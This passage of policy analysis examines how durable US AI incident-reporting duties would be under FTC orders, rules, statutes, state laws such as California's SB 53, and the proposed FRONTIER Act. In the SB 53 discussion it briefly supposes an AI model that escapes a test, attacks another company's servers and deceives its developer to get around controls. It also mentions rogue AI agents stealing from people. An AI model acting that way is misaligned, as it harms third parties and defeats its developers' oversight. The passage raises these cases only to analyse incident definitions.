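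A policy statement cannot make anyone file a report. The FTC could only announce that it considers hiding a serious incident from customers deceptive, and the next majority could vote to withdraw the statement. Section 6(b), which the FTC used for its chatbot study, is a stronger tool because it also lets the agency require annual and special reports. In the 1970s the FTC used it to make hundreds of large manufacturers file yearly financial reports, and a court upheld the program. An order to a handful of AI developers would need only a Commission vote, not a rule. But a later vote could end it, and the forfeiture for not filing is under $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

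To write an industry-wide AI rule under Section 5, the FTC would have to show that a prevalent practice is unfair or deceptive to consumers. Failing to notify the government does not obviously mislead a customer, so a court might strike the rule down before any election. Some lenders must report data breaches to the FTC, but that requirement rests on a separate financial privacy law in which Congress specifically asked for safeguards. If an AI rule survived in court, a hostile majority would need a full rulemaking to repeal it, unless the rule was recent enough for Congress to void. Until then, the majority could leave the rule in place and bring no cases under it.

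**Statute enforced only by the FTC.** Repealing a statute takes both chambers of Congress and the President, and in practice 60 senators. But a new FTC majority could stop enforcing it as easily as it could a rule, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges ordinarily cannot review an agency's decision not to bring a case. A developer that hid an incident would still be breaking the law, and a later majority could seek penalties for violations in the previous five years. That is some deterrent, but a company may reasonably bet that the same party will hold the White House for eight years.

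If a statute lets states enforce it too, a President can stop the FTC from enforcing it and still leave dozens of independently elected attorneys general free to sue. The children's privacy law lets states sue, but not against a company that the FTC is already suing for the same violation. A commission friendly to the company could therefore file a weak case and keep the states out while it lasted. States also need to learn of incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports directly, so a federal agency could not withhold the reports from them.

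Private lawsuits would help less with this reporting duty. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people need a concrete injury to sue in federal court, even when Congress has given them a right to sue. Someone robbed by a rogue AI agent could sue over the theft, but hardly anyone could show an injury from a company's failure to send the federal government a report.

### The states have already legislated

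The reporting duty already exists in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. Developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert authorities if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also publish safety frameworks, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

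No federal commission can repeal these state laws. The FTC's theory that Section 5 overrides some state AI laws would hardly apply to a duty to report incidents, because that duty does not affect a model's answers. California's legislature could repeal SB 53 by majority vote with the governor's signature, which is easier than getting a repeal through Congress, and Colorado has shown that states do change course. SB 53 can also go unenforced, because only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under it.

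Under California's SB 53, a loss of control or a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that escaped a test and attacked another company's servers without injuring anyone would not qualify on the basis of loss of control, though it might qualify if it had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no injury requirement for loss of control, so it would produce earlier warnings. How much California learns will also depend on the people who run its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

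Congress could override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on frontier models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no time limit for its preemption clause. The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws.

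*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, calls it a "bold bet" to replace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive review. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause standing, developers would have fewer legal duties than they do now. Congress could prevent that by adding a sentence that makes preemption lapse whenever the matching federal duty is not in force. The essay also notes that the bill dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could report an incident confidentially, but the bill would not protect their jobs.

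### Designs open to Congress

Congress can no longer protect commissioners from dismissal, but it can still control how agencies work. The Congressional Research Service lists options such as quorum requirements and supermajority votes, and warns that they could slow an agency down or prevent it from acting.

The FTC's quorum shows the trade-off. The agency's own rule lets two members act while three seats are empty. If a statute had required three, the commission could not have set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, settled with Air AI in March 2026, or sued anyone over the rogue agents. The Senate would gain bargaining power, because a President could not run the agency without confirmed members. But a President who wanted no enforcement could shut the agency down by dismissing one commissioner.

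A supermajority rule of four votes, combined with the cap of three seats per party, would require at least one vote from outside the President's party. The number has to be fixed at four, because if the rule were four fifths of the members in office, two commissioners from the same party could act alone on a commission of two. Under a four-vote rule, the Democrats could not have adopted the Rytr order 3–2, and the Republicans could not have canceled it 2–0. The false-claims cases that passed 5–0 would still have passed. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes from six members, no more than three of them from one party, shows the drawback. It often deadlocks, and it lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, which would be a serious defect in a commission dealing with a fast-moving danger.

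Congress could instead require three votes to adopt a decision and four to loosen or cancel it. That would make decisions last, whether good or bad. Rytr would have remained under a doubtful order for up to 20 years, and a majority that expected to lose power would have a strong reason to issue as many orders as it could before it did.

Duties written into a statute avoid these problems because they apply without a commission vote. In the robocall law, Congress banned artificial voices in words that a judge can apply without the FCC. But detailed text goes out of date. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures the computing power used in training, and a more efficient developer might build an equally dangerous model with less. The bill would let an official raise the threshold by rule, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower it.

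The FRONTIER Act also leaves much to that official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security whom the Secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, notes that one line in the definitions creates the position. If a Secretary left it empty, nobody would license the organizations that are supposed to assess the largest developers, and that part of the law would have no effect. The incident reports would be more durable, since Congress could write the definition of an incident and the 15-day deadline into the act and name a backup recipient.

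Deadlines put only weak pressure on agencies. In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to write a rule within 270 days making oil and mining companies disclose payments to governments. The SEC was more than a year late, and a court struck its rule down in 2013. After Oxfam sued, a judge found in 2015 that the agency had unlawfully delayed a replacement. The SEC issued a new version in 2016, Congress voided it in 2017, and the SEC adopted a weaker one by 3–2 in December 2020. The statute stayed in force, so the SEC had to keep trying, but a lasting rule took ten years.

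A deadline works better if the statute specifies what happens when the agency misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework in which a government center would test every frontier model, but a developer could release the model if the center had not finished in time. Cutting the center's staff would then be enough to defeat the law. Congress took the opposite approach in a 1984 hazardous waste law, which banned companies from burying certain wastes if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for setting standards. An AI law could likewise start the reporting duty on a fixed date, whether or not an agency has written a rule. Companies may then have to obey a duty before anyone has explained it, and if the law requires testing before release, a slow agency could hold up a harmless model for months.

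State enforcement is the best protection against a hostile federal agency, but fifty attorneys general may interpret the same duty differently, and some use their lawsuits to campaign for higher office. Private suits are even harder to control. Illinois lets people sue over the misuse of their biometric data, and the threat of suits made companies careful there while they were careless elsewhere. But a 2023 ruling over employees' fingerprint scans exposed the restaurant chain White Castle to damages that the company said could exceed $17 billion, and the next year the legislature reduced what people could recover. Legislators are more likely to repeal a penalty that is too large to be credible, and officials are more likely to promise not to collect it, as they did with TikTok.

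### The veto

Each of these designs would take power from a President, who can veto it. Justice Gorsuch warned of this problem in *Slaughter* when discussing powers Congress has already given away. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and no party has held two thirds of the Senate since the 1960s. A Democratic Congress in 2027 could pass a quorum rule for the FTC, but Trump would probably veto it.

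The veto is less of an obstacle when Congress is granting a new power, because a President who wants the power has to accept its conditions. Congress should therefore put limits in the original bill. Once the law exists, the veto helps protect it, since a later Congress that wanted to repeal a reporting duty would also need a President willing to sign the repeal.

Trump has said he wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard. In exchange, Democrats could ask for duties written into the statute and enforcement by the states. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows that bargain, combining preemption of state laws with a role for state attorneys general. If Congress passes preemption first and leaves enforcement for a later bill, Democrats will lose their main bargaining leverage.
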